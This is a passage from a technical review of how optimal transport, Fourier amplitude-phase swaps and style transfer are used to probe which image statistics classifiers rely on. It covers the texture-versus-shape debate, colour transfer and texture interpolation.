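The map multiplies each frequency by a positive number and leaves its phase unchanged. If the transform is scaled to preserve distances, the average squared change is the sum of (√p(k) − √q(k))² over all frequencies. The earlier two-pixel example, with target covariance [[2, 1], [1, 2]], meets this condition. Its two frequencies are the sum and the difference of the pixels, with target powers 3 and 1 and source powers 1 and 1. The map multiplies them by √3 and 1, so the average squared change is (√3 − 1)² ≈ 0.536, as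 before.

*Convolutional Monge Mapping Normalization for learning on sleep data* (Gnassounou, Flamary and Gramfort, 2023) used this filter to make brain recordings from different people comparable. It also derived a simple formula for the Wasserstein barycentre, which otherwise requires repeated matrix calculations. At each frequency, the formula averages the square roots of the classes' powers and squares the result, so powers of 1 and 9 give 4 rather than their ordinary average of 5.

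The filter copies whatever is in the target spectrum, including its flaws. *Convolutional Monge Mapping between EEG Datasets to Support Independent Component Labeling* (Meek, Mendoza-Cardenas and Brockmeier, 2025) maps European brain recordings to the spectrum of American ones. The filter suppresses the 50 Hz hum of European power lines and amplifies the signal at 60 Hz, the frequency of American power lines.

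*Multi-Source and Test-Time Domain Adaptation on Multivariate Signals using Spatio-Temporal Monge Alignment* (2024) warns that a filter as long as the signal matches the spectra perfectly but may erase the information that distinguishes the classes. This loss would be a problem when adapting a classifier to new recordings, but it would be the aim of an erasure experiment.

For a 224 × 224 greyscale image, which has 50,176 pixels, the filter needs at most 50,176 factors, while the full matrix has 2.5 billion entries. In a colour texture, the red, green and blue waves are correlated, so *Quantum Optimal Transport for Tensor Field Processing* (2016) describes the power spectrum as a 3 × 3 matrix at each frequency. The transport map then mixes the three channels and can change the phases within each.

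### Rescaling a class and swapping two images

Gaussian transport multiplies a given frequency by the same factor in every image of a class, whereas swapping amplitudes between two individual images uses a different factor for each pair. Suppose the amplitude at some frequency is 1 in half of the source images and 3 in the other half, and 2 in half of the target images and 6 in the other half. The average powers are 5 and 20, so the transport factor is √(20/5) = 2. Transport then changes 1 to 2 and 3 to 6, for an average squared change of 5. A swap might instead change 1 to 6 and 3 to 2, for an average squared change of 13.

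Exchanging Fourier amplitudes between two images of the same class still alters them, whereas Gaussian transport from a class to itself leaves every image unchanged. If the class is Gaussian, its amplitudes follow a Rayleigh distribution, and exchanging them between two random images produces an average squared change of (4 − π)/2, or 43%, of the class's total variance.

An amplitude swap and a class-wide filter both give the source class the target's power spectrum, but the swap transfers the whole distribution of the target's amplitudes, including any higher-order structure in them. It also breaks any link between amplitudes and phases within an image. A network's response to a swap is therefore less specific to covariances than its response to a class-wide filter.

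### Cotton and lace

Ricci and colleagues used swaps in the texture experiment described earlier, in which a network learned to use amplitudes before phases. They took greyscale photographs of cotton and lace from the ALOT texture dataset. The classifier had only 30 hidden units, or about 7,700 parameters for patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained it to output 1 for cotton and −1 for lace by minimising the squared error, and held back 20% of the data for testing.

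The amplitude at frequency zero is the brightness of a patch, so swapping phases leaves brightness with the amplitudes unless one centres the patches first. In the early stage, when the network relied on amplitudes, it may therefore have used differences in both means and covariances, and this test can't show which it used first.

### Why phases alone are hard to learn

To measure how hard phases are to learn, Ricci and colleagues built two artificial classes with the same mean and covariances. One consists of Gaussian noise. The other starts as the same noise, but at one frequency they replace the phase φ with

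φ + ε sin φ + U,

where U is 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° with equal probability. The sine term makes some phases more common than others. On its own, it would also change the covariances, because the average of e^(2iφ) would no longer be zero. The random quarter turns prevent this, since e^(2iU) is 1 or −1 equally often. But e^(4iU) is always 1, so a trace of the sine term survives in the fourth-order statistics. The classes differ only along two directions in pixel space, the cosine wave and the sine wave at the altered frequency.

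The learner is a single neuron trained by SGD on a new sample at each step. The theorem assumes a flat spectrum, meaning that every frequency has the same power. With d inputs and a suitably small learning rate,

- if the number of samples is far below d³, the overlap between the weights and both special directions tends to zero as d grows;
- if it is far above d³ log² d, both overlaps stay above some fixed value with a probability that tends to one.

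Near a random starting point, the useful part of the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the overlap, or about 1/d², where d is the number of inputs. This corresponds to an information exponent of 4. In simulations with 100 inputs, the neuron failed to find the directions with on the order of d or d² samples, but succeeded with d³. For a 16 × 16 patch, which has 256 inputs, d³ is about 17 million, and for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072, it is about 29 billion.

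The proof assumes that the neuron responds equally to z and −z, which rules out the usual ReLU. Ricci and colleagues describe the assumption as a technical convenience that doesn't change the analysis qualitatively.

### How the spectrum of natural images helps

The cotton and lace network needed far fewer than d³ samples to start using phases. One likely reason is that the amplitudes of natural images fall roughly as 1/f with frequency f instead of staying flat, so a few low-frequency waves account for most of the variance. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) report in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* that only 5 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance.

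Ricci and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks on three versions of the textures. The first was unedited, the second had every amplitude set to one, and the third gave each lace patch the amplitudes of a cotton patch, so both classes had the same natural spectrum. In both edited versions, only the phases distinguish the classes. Flat amplitudes delayed learning considerably, but the shared natural spectrum removed much of the delay. The pattern held for patches of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, in averages over eight initialisations.

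The result also held for photographs. Ricci and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and fungi, using SGD with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001. They removed the mean image of each class and scaled all three versions of the data to the same mean and standard deviation. The network began to learn later from images with flat amplitudes than from images that shared an average natural spectrum.

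On CIFAR-100, they replaced the amplitudes of all classes with those of the first class. Averaged over three runs, the same ordering appeared with SGD at a learning rate of 0.005 and with Adam at 0.001. For both photograph datasets, they plotted test loss over training, which shows how much sooner learning starts but not how many more images the network classifies correctly.

Ricci and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the variance λ of the inputs at the altered frequency. The useful part of the loss near the start is about λ²/d². If λ stays constant as d grows, it scales as 1/d², as in the theorem. If λ is about √d, it rises to 1/d, the size expected from a second-order pattern, and the number of samples needed drops to slightly more than d. They present this as a conjecture because they did not compute how random fluctuations between samples affect the result.

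A simulation with d = 300 inputs agreed with the conjecture. Six frequencies had high variance, and one of these carried the altered phase. The neuron first aligned with all six, then dropped the five that didn't help and settled on the right one within d³, or 27 million, steps. The loss began to fall only after about a million steps, roughly ten times as long as the neuron took to find the six frequencies.

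Noise could explain part of the delay with flat amplitudes, because flattening gives the finest detail, including camera noise and compression errors, as much power as the broad shapes. Ramesh and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They estimated that in a dataset of outdoor scenes, the noise was weaker than the signal even along the directions with the least variance. Nobody seems to have measured this for the images that Ricci and colleagues flattened.

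### Swaps in photographs

The covariances of photographs depend on position, so the clean split between amplitudes and phases fails, and phases can carry low-order information.

For example, suppose that every image in class A is a row of four pixels, with +1 or −1 at the first pixel, with equal probability, and zeros elsewhere. Class B is the same, except that the non-zero value is at the second pixel. Both classes have a mean of zero at every pixel, and all Fourier amplitudes are 1 in every image. The classes differ only in their phases, yet the variance of the first pixel is 1 in class A and 0 in class B. A classifier that uses only second-order statistics could separate the classes perfectly.

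For the same reason, giving all photographs the same amplitudes doesn't make the class covariances equal. The ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with a shared spectrum may have learned partly from second-order differences in layout, such as how brightness varies in the upper half of the picture. Subtracting the class means doesn't prevent this. The texture experiment gives better evidence about higher-order structure, because a patch cut from a piece of cloth has no fixed top or centre.

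Swapping the amplitudes and phases of photographs can test whether a network relies on correlations averaged over position or on the rest of the image. If it relies on the amplitudes, its answers don't depend on where things are. If it relies on the phases, it may be responding to edges and outlines, or just to a bright top and a dark bottom. One could distinguish these last two cases by swapping phases between images that already have the same mean and covariance at every position, for example after the Gaussian transport used for grafting.

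Experiments on individual photographs also show that the outcome is unstable. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) gave a picture of a revolver the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. A convolutional network labelled it "jigsaw puzzle", although people could still see the revolver. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often such flips occur. Yıldırım swapped amplitudes and phases between photographs and tested two networks that classified about 78% of ordinary photographs correctly. Their answers matched the photograph that supplied the phases only about 14% of the time. They didn't necessarily follow the amplitudes the rest of the time, because they had 100 classes to choose from and the swapped images look noisy.

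How much a network relies on amplitudes depends partly on its training images. Chen and colleagues added training images that combined the phases of one picture with the amplitudes of another, and gave each the label of the picture that supplied the phases. This cut one network's error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% to 18.3%.

Yıldırım also exchanged the signs or phases of activity inside four trained networks. After exchanges in the late layers, 75% to 91% of the answers matched the image that had supplied the signs or phases. But for ordinary networks, "phase" here means the sign of each internal number, so the result gives little evidence about whether a network uses the phases of its input.

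### An earlier test with filtered images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, had already used the Fourier transform to test whether networks depend on superficial statistics. They removed frequencies from images, which is an extreme case of the filter above in which every factor is 0 or 1. They chose filters that left the objects recognisable, but they judged this from example pictures and did not test it on people.

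One filter kept only the low frequencies. For CIFAR-10, it kept frequencies within 11 steps of zero, or 377 of the 1,024 in each colour channel. For SVHN, it kept those within 4.25 steps, or 61. The other filter deleted each frequency with a probability of 10%, using the same random selection for every image. Jo and Bengio trained convolutional networks with 92 and 200 layers on one version of the data and tested them on all versions. The table gives the 200-layer network's error rates on CIFAR-10.

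| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-frequency test images | Randomly filtered test images | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% | 18.15 |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% | 10.74 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% | 28.29 |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% | 1.88 |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors when the high frequencies were removed. The low-frequency images still contained the information it needed, since a network trained on them had an error rate of only 7.07% on such images. The gaps were smaller on SVHN, up to 7.89 percentage points. More than doubling the network's depth barely changed the gaps on either dataset. Jo and Bengio used a single random seed, but a gap of 18 or 28 points is too large to be explained by random initialisation.

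They concluded that deep networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. The results support the narrower claim that the networks depended on the frequency content of their training images. Filtering removes both the amplitude and the phase of a wave, so it can't show whether the networks relied on pairwise or higher-order structure. It also doesn't favor any particular wrong class, so the extra errors may only reflect how unfamiliar the filtered images look.

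Training on all three versions closed most of the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that the network had learned anything more abstract. They thought it had more likely become robust to these particular filters.

Ramesh and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on ImageNet. People could not recognise the objects in images filtered to a band of high frequencies, but a network trained only on such images reached about 65% accuracy, so that band contained plenty of information about the class. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, when tested on images without the low frequencies.

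## Changing the colour and texture of single images

Most of the edits described so far transfer statistics measured over thousands of images, with each image as one point in a high-dimensional space. The same maps can edit a single photograph if each point is one of its pixels. Optimal transport between pixel colours recolours the photograph, and using a trained network's activations instead of colours changes its texture too. Researchers have used such edits to test whether fully trained classifiers recognise objects by texture or by shape.

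### Colour transfer

A pixel's red, green and blue values are the coordinates of a point in colour space, so a 224 × 224 photograph is a cloud of 50,176 points in three dimensions. Colour transfer moves the cloud of a source photograph onto the cloud of another photograph, the palette, changing each pixel's colour but not its position in the image.

The covariance matrix of an image's pixel colours has only nine entries, which can be estimated from tens of thousands of pixels. Gaussian transport between the colours of two images therefore avoids the shortage of data that hampers it between classes of images.

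Grogan and Dahyot (2017), in *Robust Registration of Gaussian Mixtures for Colour Transfer*, credit the pioneering method to Reinhard and colleagues, who gave each colour channel its own gain and offset. If a channel has mean m and standard deviation s in the source, and m′ and s′ in the palette, the new value is

T(x) = m′ + (s′/s)(x − m).

Suppose red has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the source, and a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the palette. A red value of 0.5 lies one standard deviation above the source mean, so it becomes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A value of 0.7 becomes 1.2, which is outside the permitted range.

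This is Gaussian transport with diagonal covariance matrices, so the general map reduces to the earlier formula for a single value, applied to each channel separately.

The channelwise map leaves the correlations between channels unchanged, so it can produce colours that the palette doesn't contain. Suppose half of the source pixels have red and green values of (0.2, 0.2) and the other half (0.8, 0.8), while the palette consists of red pixels (0.9, 0.1) and green pixels (0.1, 0.9) in equal numbers. Blue is 0.1 throughout both images. Red and green each have a mean of 0.5 in both images, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the source and 0.4 in the palette. The map sends the source pixels to (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), which are almost black and yellow. Reinhard and colleagues reduced this problem by working in the ℓαβ colour space, which has one axis for lightness and two for colour contrasts.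 These axes are much less correlated in natural scenes than red, green and blue.

Pitié and colleagues matched the palette's whole colour distribution using only one-dimensional maps. According to Grogan and Dahyot, the algorithm projects all pixels onto a line through colour space, applies the quantile map along that line, and repeats this with lines in other directions until the two colour distributions match. This works because two distributions are identical if their projections onto every line are identical.

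The round blob and the X-shaped cloud described earlier show why the projection direction has to change. Both have the same marginals, so a quantile map along either axis does nothing. When the points are projected onto a diagonal, however, half of the X's points land at exactly zero and almost none of the blob's do, so a quantile map along the diagonal changes the cloud.

The procedure gives the source the palette's colours, but not necessarily with the smallest possible change. It also returns a list of new colours instead of a formula, so it doesn't define how to change a colour that was absent from the source.

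Colour systems that use hue need a different kind of sorting, because hue is an angle. A hue of 350° is 20° from a hue of 10°, although the numbers differ by 340. Delon and colleagues prove that for costs that are convex in the distance, one can always find an optimal matching by cutting the circle at some point and matching the values in order along the resulting line.

### Why an exact colour match can look wrong

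An exact match copies the proportions of the palette's colours as well as the colours themselves. Suppose the source is 70% blue sky and 30% green grass, and the palette is 40% grey sky and 60% dry grass. Only 40% of the pixels can become grey, so sky pixels making up 30% of the picture must turn the colour of dry grass. Ferradans and colleagues point out that colour clouds often consist of groups like these, and that exact transport can't match the groups to each other when their sizes differ.

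Their remedy lets the map use some palette colours more than once and others less than once. In the example, if each palette colour can be used up to twice, there is enough grey for the whole sky. Each source colour then moves to a weighted average of the palette colours it is matched with.

Ferradans and colleagues also reduced the amplification of noise in flat areas by penalising maps that shift similar colours by very different amounts. This penalty works only with the relaxed matching. They cite a proof that, in one dimension, adding a standard smoothness penalty to a strict one-to-one match leaves the optimal map unchanged.

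Other methods repair the picture afterwards. Pitié and colleagues later added a step that keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels close to those in the original photograph. Grogan and Dahyot describe fitting a smooth function to the exact transport map and recolouring the picture with that function.

### From colours to textures

Randomly shuffling a photograph's pixels leaves its colour cloud unchanged but destroys its textures. Texture transfer therefore requires points that describe the neighbourhood of each position. A point can be a patch (the pixel values in a small square) or a list of activations from a trained network.

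Most methods take the activations from VGG, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. At each position in a layer, VGG computes a vector of 64 to 512 numbers, one per channel. An image therefore gives one cloud of vectors per layer, and the maps used for colour transfer can also move these clouds.

Style transfer gives a content image the texture and colours of a style image. Adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a fast method by Huang and Belongie, gives each activation channel of the content image the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the style image. Reinhard and colleagues applied the same formula to colours instead of activations. A second network, the decoder, turns the changed activations back into a picture.

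Risser (2020), in *Optimal Textures*, applied the repeated one-dimensional matching of Pitié and colleagues to activations. His algorithm starts from random noise to synthesise a texture, or from a photograph to transfer a style. It passes the picture through VGG-19, matches the distribution of activations in one layer to that of the example along many random directions, and decodes the result. It does this for five layers, from the deepest to the shallowest, then repeats the cycle because each layer's match disturbs the others. Risser uses "first order statistics" to refer to the entire distribution of the activations, not just their averages.

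The table shows how the methods correspond.

| Statistics matched | Applied to colours | Applied to activations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of each channel | Reinhard's gain and offset | AdaIN |
| Means and all covariances | Gaussian transport in colour space | Gaussian transport between activations |
| Whole distribution | Pitié's repeated one-dimensional maps | Risser's repeated one-dimensional maps |

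Style transfer edits don't correspond to a single order of pixel statistics. Activations are nonlinear functions of many pixels, so even their means can depend on higher-order pixel statistics. Style transfer experiments therefore can't directly show whether a network uses covariances or third-order moments of the pixels.

### Gram matrices and transport distances

The method that made neural style transfer popular, by Gatys and colleagues, uses neither transport nor a decoder. It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the activations have the same Gram matrices as those of the example texture. An entry of a Gram matrix is the product of two channels' activations, averaged over all positions. If the activations have mean vector m and covariance matrix C, the Gram matrix is

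G = C + m mᵀ.

The Gram matrix combines the mean and the covariance, so different means and covariances can give the same matrix. For example, a channel with mean 0.6 and variance 0.64 has the Gram entry 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and so does a channel with mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. Matching Gram matrices doesn't distinguish these channels, but the squared transport distance between two Gaussians with these statistics is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

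Vacher, Davila and colleagues (2020), in *Texture Interpolation for Probing Visual Perception*, replaced the Gram comparison with the transport distance between Gaussians,

|m − m′|² + trace(C + C′ − 2(C^½ C′ C^½)^½).

For distributions that aren't Gaussian, this formula usually gives only a lower bound on the transport distance. It is exact if both distributions are elliptical, meaning that their contours of equal density are ellipses around the mean, and if density falls off from one contour to the next in the same way in both. Vacher and colleagues found that VGG activations were closer to elliptical for 32 natural textures than for 32 ordinary photographs. This may explain why methods that match only means and covariances reproduce textures well and scenes badly.

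When Vacher and colleagues tried to generate a texture halfway between two others, they obtained a uniform blend with the transport distance, but pictures made of separate patches of the two textures with Gram matrices.

A one-channel example suggests why. Suppose the channel's activation is always 0 in texture A and always 2 in texture B. A uniform blend could have the value 1 everywhere, while a patchwork would have 0 in one half of the picture and 2 in the other. The Gram entries are 0 for A, 4 for B, 1 for the blend and 2 for the patchwork. The average squared difference from the Gram entries of the two textures is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 for the blend and (4 + 4)/2 = 4 for the patchwork, so minimising it produces the patchwork. The transport formula gives an average of 1 for the blend and 2 for the patchwork, because the patchwork has the same mean as the blend but a variance of 1.

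Vacher and colleagues also obtained patchy pictures with the transport distance when they used a VGG with random weights, so the formula isn't the whole explanation. They compared the blends by eye, on a limited number of examples.

In *A Generative Model for Texture Synthesis Based on Optimal Transport*, Houdard, Papadakis and colleagues (2020) minimised the transport cost between the full distributions, without assuming a shape for them. Their method works with raw patches as well as with activations. They note that Gram matching gives no meaningful results with patches. On activations, it can leave inconsistent colours or checkerboard patterns.

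### The shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer to test convolutional networks (CNNs) that were already trained. Their images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. As in the grafting test, each image contains conflicting evidence for two classes.

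The experiment used 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. For man-made objects, the texture pictures showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. All four networks in the main experiment classified all of these pictures correctly, so a wrong answer on a combined image was unlikely to result from a network failing to recognise one of the original pictures.

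The iterative method of Gatys and colleagues combined the shape of one picture with the texture of another, making five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. This gave 1,280 images, but the 80 with the same category for both did not count. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

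The table gives the share of answers that matched the shape, among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The shape share leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. A network that gave the shape for 11% of images, the texture for 39% and something else for the other half would have a shape share of 22%. Geirhos and colleagues do plot how often each network gave either the shape or the texture, and the published grafting results lack this kind of information.

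In a control experiment, people who were told to ignore shape and report the texture still often chose the shape. In another, they were told to report the shape, and they answered almost exactly as they had with neutral instructions.

### Training on pictures with random textures

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the networks' preference came from their architecture or from their training images. They used AdaIN to give every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. This mostly preserved the outlines, but the local texture no longer indicated the class.

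They chose AdaIN partly because the iterative method would have taken far too long for the whole dataset. Using different methods for training and testing also kept the network from doing well on the test just by adapting to the quirks of one method.

Unlike QLEACE, this form of erasure can't leak the label, because the choice of painting doesn't depend on the picture's class.

When a ResNet-50 was trained on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet, the share of its answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either shape or texture, rose from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from the ImageNet training data, not the network's design. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection, had a similar bias, so the cause isn't specific to ImageNet.

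BagNet-9, a version of ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ignores how they fit together, was then used to test whether any local cues remained. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among its five best guesses, was 70.0% when it was trained and tested on ImageNet and 10.0% when it was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. Chance is 0.5% for 1,000 classes, so AdaIN removed most of the local information but not all of it, as expected of a method that matches only the mean and spread of each channel.

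Features learned from the restyled pictures transferred well to ordinary ones. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet, whereas the standard network had only 16.4% on restyled pictures. Training on both datasets reduced the average error on corrupted images from the baseline network's 76.7 to 69.3, while training on the restyled pictures alone gave 77.3. The improvement may not come from a better use of shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites work which found that restyled training images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

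### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dispute the conclusion about texture. They argue that the texture in the combined images also carries colour and pieces of outline, and that it has an advantage in networks that pool evidence over the whole picture because it fills the background as well as the object. They also suspect that the silhouette icons biased people towards shape. More generally, they object that a network can follow the most conspicuous cue when cues conflict without needing that cue on ordinary photographs.

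They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the global shape. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape, such as the outlines of parts. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces but keeping strong edges. Converting a picture to greyscale removes the colour.

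The test set had 50 ImageNet pictures for each of 16 categories. Twenty people classified them by clicking on words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unedited pictures.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
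| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy without fine texture but little more than a quarter when local shape was broken up. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was broken up. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, had the results closest to people's. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs aren't inherently biased towards texture and mainly rely on local shape.

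The pattern also held within ImageNet. When a ResNet-50 was tested on all 1,000 classes, its performance on 88% of them fell more from losing local shape than from losing texture. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which have distinctive repeating patterns.

Burgert and colleagues made two choices that may have affected the numbers. They mostly selected pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. Counting the network's top answer instead raised the figure for disrupted local shape from 27.6 to 36.1 but left the ranking of the cues unchanged.

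### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on other kinds of image, training a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five medical and five remote-sensing datasets. They rescaled the scores so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the accuracy on unedited images, because the datasets differ in difficulty and number of classes.

For most of the medical datasets, removing colour caused a large drop in performance, as expected for stained tissue and skin photographs. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour. Smoothing the texture caused a moderate drop on tissue and blood cells and a small one on retinas and skin lesions.

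Smoothing the texture substantially reduced accuracy on every remote-sensing dataset, and removing colour also reduced it. Many classes in these datasets, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns without a characteristic outline. Shuffling reduced accuracy less than it did on ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues report these results as curves and averages per domain, and conclude that the cues a network relies on depend on the data as well as on the architecture and training.

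### How both results can hold

Conflict tests and suppression tests measure different things. Suppose texture contributes 3 units of evidence for the correct class and shape contributes 2, and the network needs 1.5 units to answer correctly. If texture and shape point to different classes, the network chooses the texture's class. If either cue is removed from an ordinary photograph, the network still answers correctly. A conflict test would therefore indicate a texture bias, while a suppression test would indicate that the network doesn't depend on texture.

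The two groups also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues call any region with uniform statistics a texture, including a heap of bottles. Burgert and colleagues limit the term to fine detail and repeating surface patterns, and count the outlines of parts as local shape. A network that recognises the heap by its bottle necks uses texture under the first definition and local shape under the second.

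The edits by Burgert and colleagues also remove unequal amounts of each cue. The researchers measured texture by local contrast and fine detail, and shape by how well edges and brightness gradients agree with the original. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, but shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. A Gaussian blur removed more texture, leaving 35%, but it also reduced the shape score to 66%.

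Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters leave residual texture and that no edit can isolate a cue perfectly. They note that shuffling creates artificial block edges, which could disturb a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Some modern training recipes hide parts of images, which may better prepare networks for shuffled images. The human results come from brief exposures and only 16 categories.

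A BagNet restricted to patches of 33 × 33 pixels reached a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ImageNet, against 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. Pieces 37 pixels wide therefore contain enough information for good accuracy, yet the basic ResNet-50 mostly failed when the pieces were shuffled. It may use the arrangement of the pieces, or the false edges between them may disrupt its predictions. Training a network on shuffled images and testing it on new shuffled images would show how much information the shuffling destroys.

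A control by Geirhos and colleagues partly supports the objection about backgrounds. They cut textures into the shape of an object and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, although Geirhos and colleagues found the results harder to interpret because shape and texture weren't cleanly separated.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that training can greatly change which cues a network uses, and Geirhos and colleagues did not claim that the texture bias was built into CNNs. There is still good evidence that older ImageNet networks followed the transferred texture when it conflicted with the shape. But this doesn't show that they needed fine texture to recognise ordinary photographs, and the suppression results are evidence that they mostly didn't. Neither study tracked networks during training, so neither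 shows whether the networks learned to use the cues in a particular order.

### Textures between two textures

Transport can also interpolate between two textures. For a weight t between 0 and 1, Vacher and colleagues looked for an image whose activations minimise the weighted sum of transport distances to the two textures, much as a Wasserstein barycentre does. They used these images to study human and animal vision.

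To measure how people perceive the path, they showed three textures with weights t₁ < t₂ < t₃ and asked whether the first two or the last two looked more alike. They assumed that people place each texture on an internal scale f(t) and compare the gaps, with some random error. For example, if f(t) = t², the weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The gaps are 0.24 and 0.56, so a person should usually call the first pair more alike. Fitting f to many such choices recovers its shape.

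Two groups of eight people took part online, each judging three texture pairs. One group saw paths from a Gaussian texture to a natural one with the same power spectrum, so only the higher-order structure changed. Their combined scale was roughly S-shaped, but individually, three people had a nearly linear scale, three an S-shaped one, and two a scale that rose quickly and then flattened. For paths between unrelated textures, the shape depended on the pair. Equal steps in t therefore don't generally look equal. Each scale was precise enough to be clearly distinguished from random answers.

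Vacher and colleagues also recorded from neurons in a macaque monkey while it looked at textures along paths from Gaussian to natural. They tried to tell from the neurons' activity whether the monkey was seeing the Gaussian texture or one further along the path. Accuracy did not improve as t increased in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but it rose roughly in proportion to t in V4, a later area. The result fits the view that V1 responds mainly to the spectrum and later areas to higher-order structure, but it comes from six neurons in V1 and five in V4.

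Madar, Oren and Avidan (2026), in *Texture Interpolation as Texton Matching*, studied which parts of two textures an interpolation should combine. A simple blend averages the activations at the same position in both pictures, even when the contents are unrelated, such as a crack in dried mud and a fibre in a piece of fur. Madar et al. kept the encoder and decoder of an existing texture model fixed and changed only which positions are paired. The model describes each position by a vector of 384 numbers, which they call a texton, after Julesz's term for the local elements of a texture.

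Their main method, a soft form of optimal transport, matches each texton of the first texture to several similar textons of the second, then moves it towards their weighted average. They also tried exact one-to-one transport and the Gaussian map. They scored 1,000 midpoints between pairs of textures with the kernel inception distance (KID), which compares the features of generated and real pictures and is lower when those features are more alike.

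| Pairing | KID |
|---|---|
| Same position | 0.030 |
| Gaussian transport | 0.024 |
| Soft transport | 0.021 |
| Exact one-to-one transport | 0.033 |

Most of the improvement came from matching means and covariances. Exact transport did no better than pairing by position, but its midpoints lay more evenly between the two textures than soft transport's. In a separate comparison on 200 pairs with identical rendering, soft transport lowered KID by 38%, whereas exact transport's small improvement was within the statistical uncertainty.

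Soft transport shrinks the cloud of textons because it averages several partners. The covariance of the target textons is the covariance of these averages plus the average spread of the partners around them, and the method loses that spread. Madar and colleagues' default setting kept only 38% of the target's variance, so the path doesn't end at the second texture.

The low KID scores aren't clear evidence for matching by appearance either. In a second pretrained model, Texture Mixer, moving every texton towards the average of the second texture, regardless of which textons resemble each other, gave a KID of 0.0090. This was about the same as soft transport's 0.0093 and better than positional blending's 0.0121. In the main model, however, pairing textons at random gave about four times the KID of soft transport, even though both used the same target textons.

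Madar and colleagues blended a texture with a shifted copy of itself to compare pairing by position with pairing by appearance. Pairing by position gave results closer to the original for small shifts, but pairing by appearance became better once the shift reached somewhere between 16 and 64 pixels.

The general image generator GPT-Image-1.5, given two textures and a written description of the midpoint, scored 0.0051 on 120 pairs, compared with 0.0190 for soft transport. It makes each picture separately, so it doesn't provide a continuous path with a controllable weight. Madar and colleagues included no human judgements. The three-texture comparison that Vacher and colleagues used could show whether the transitions with better scores also look more even to people.
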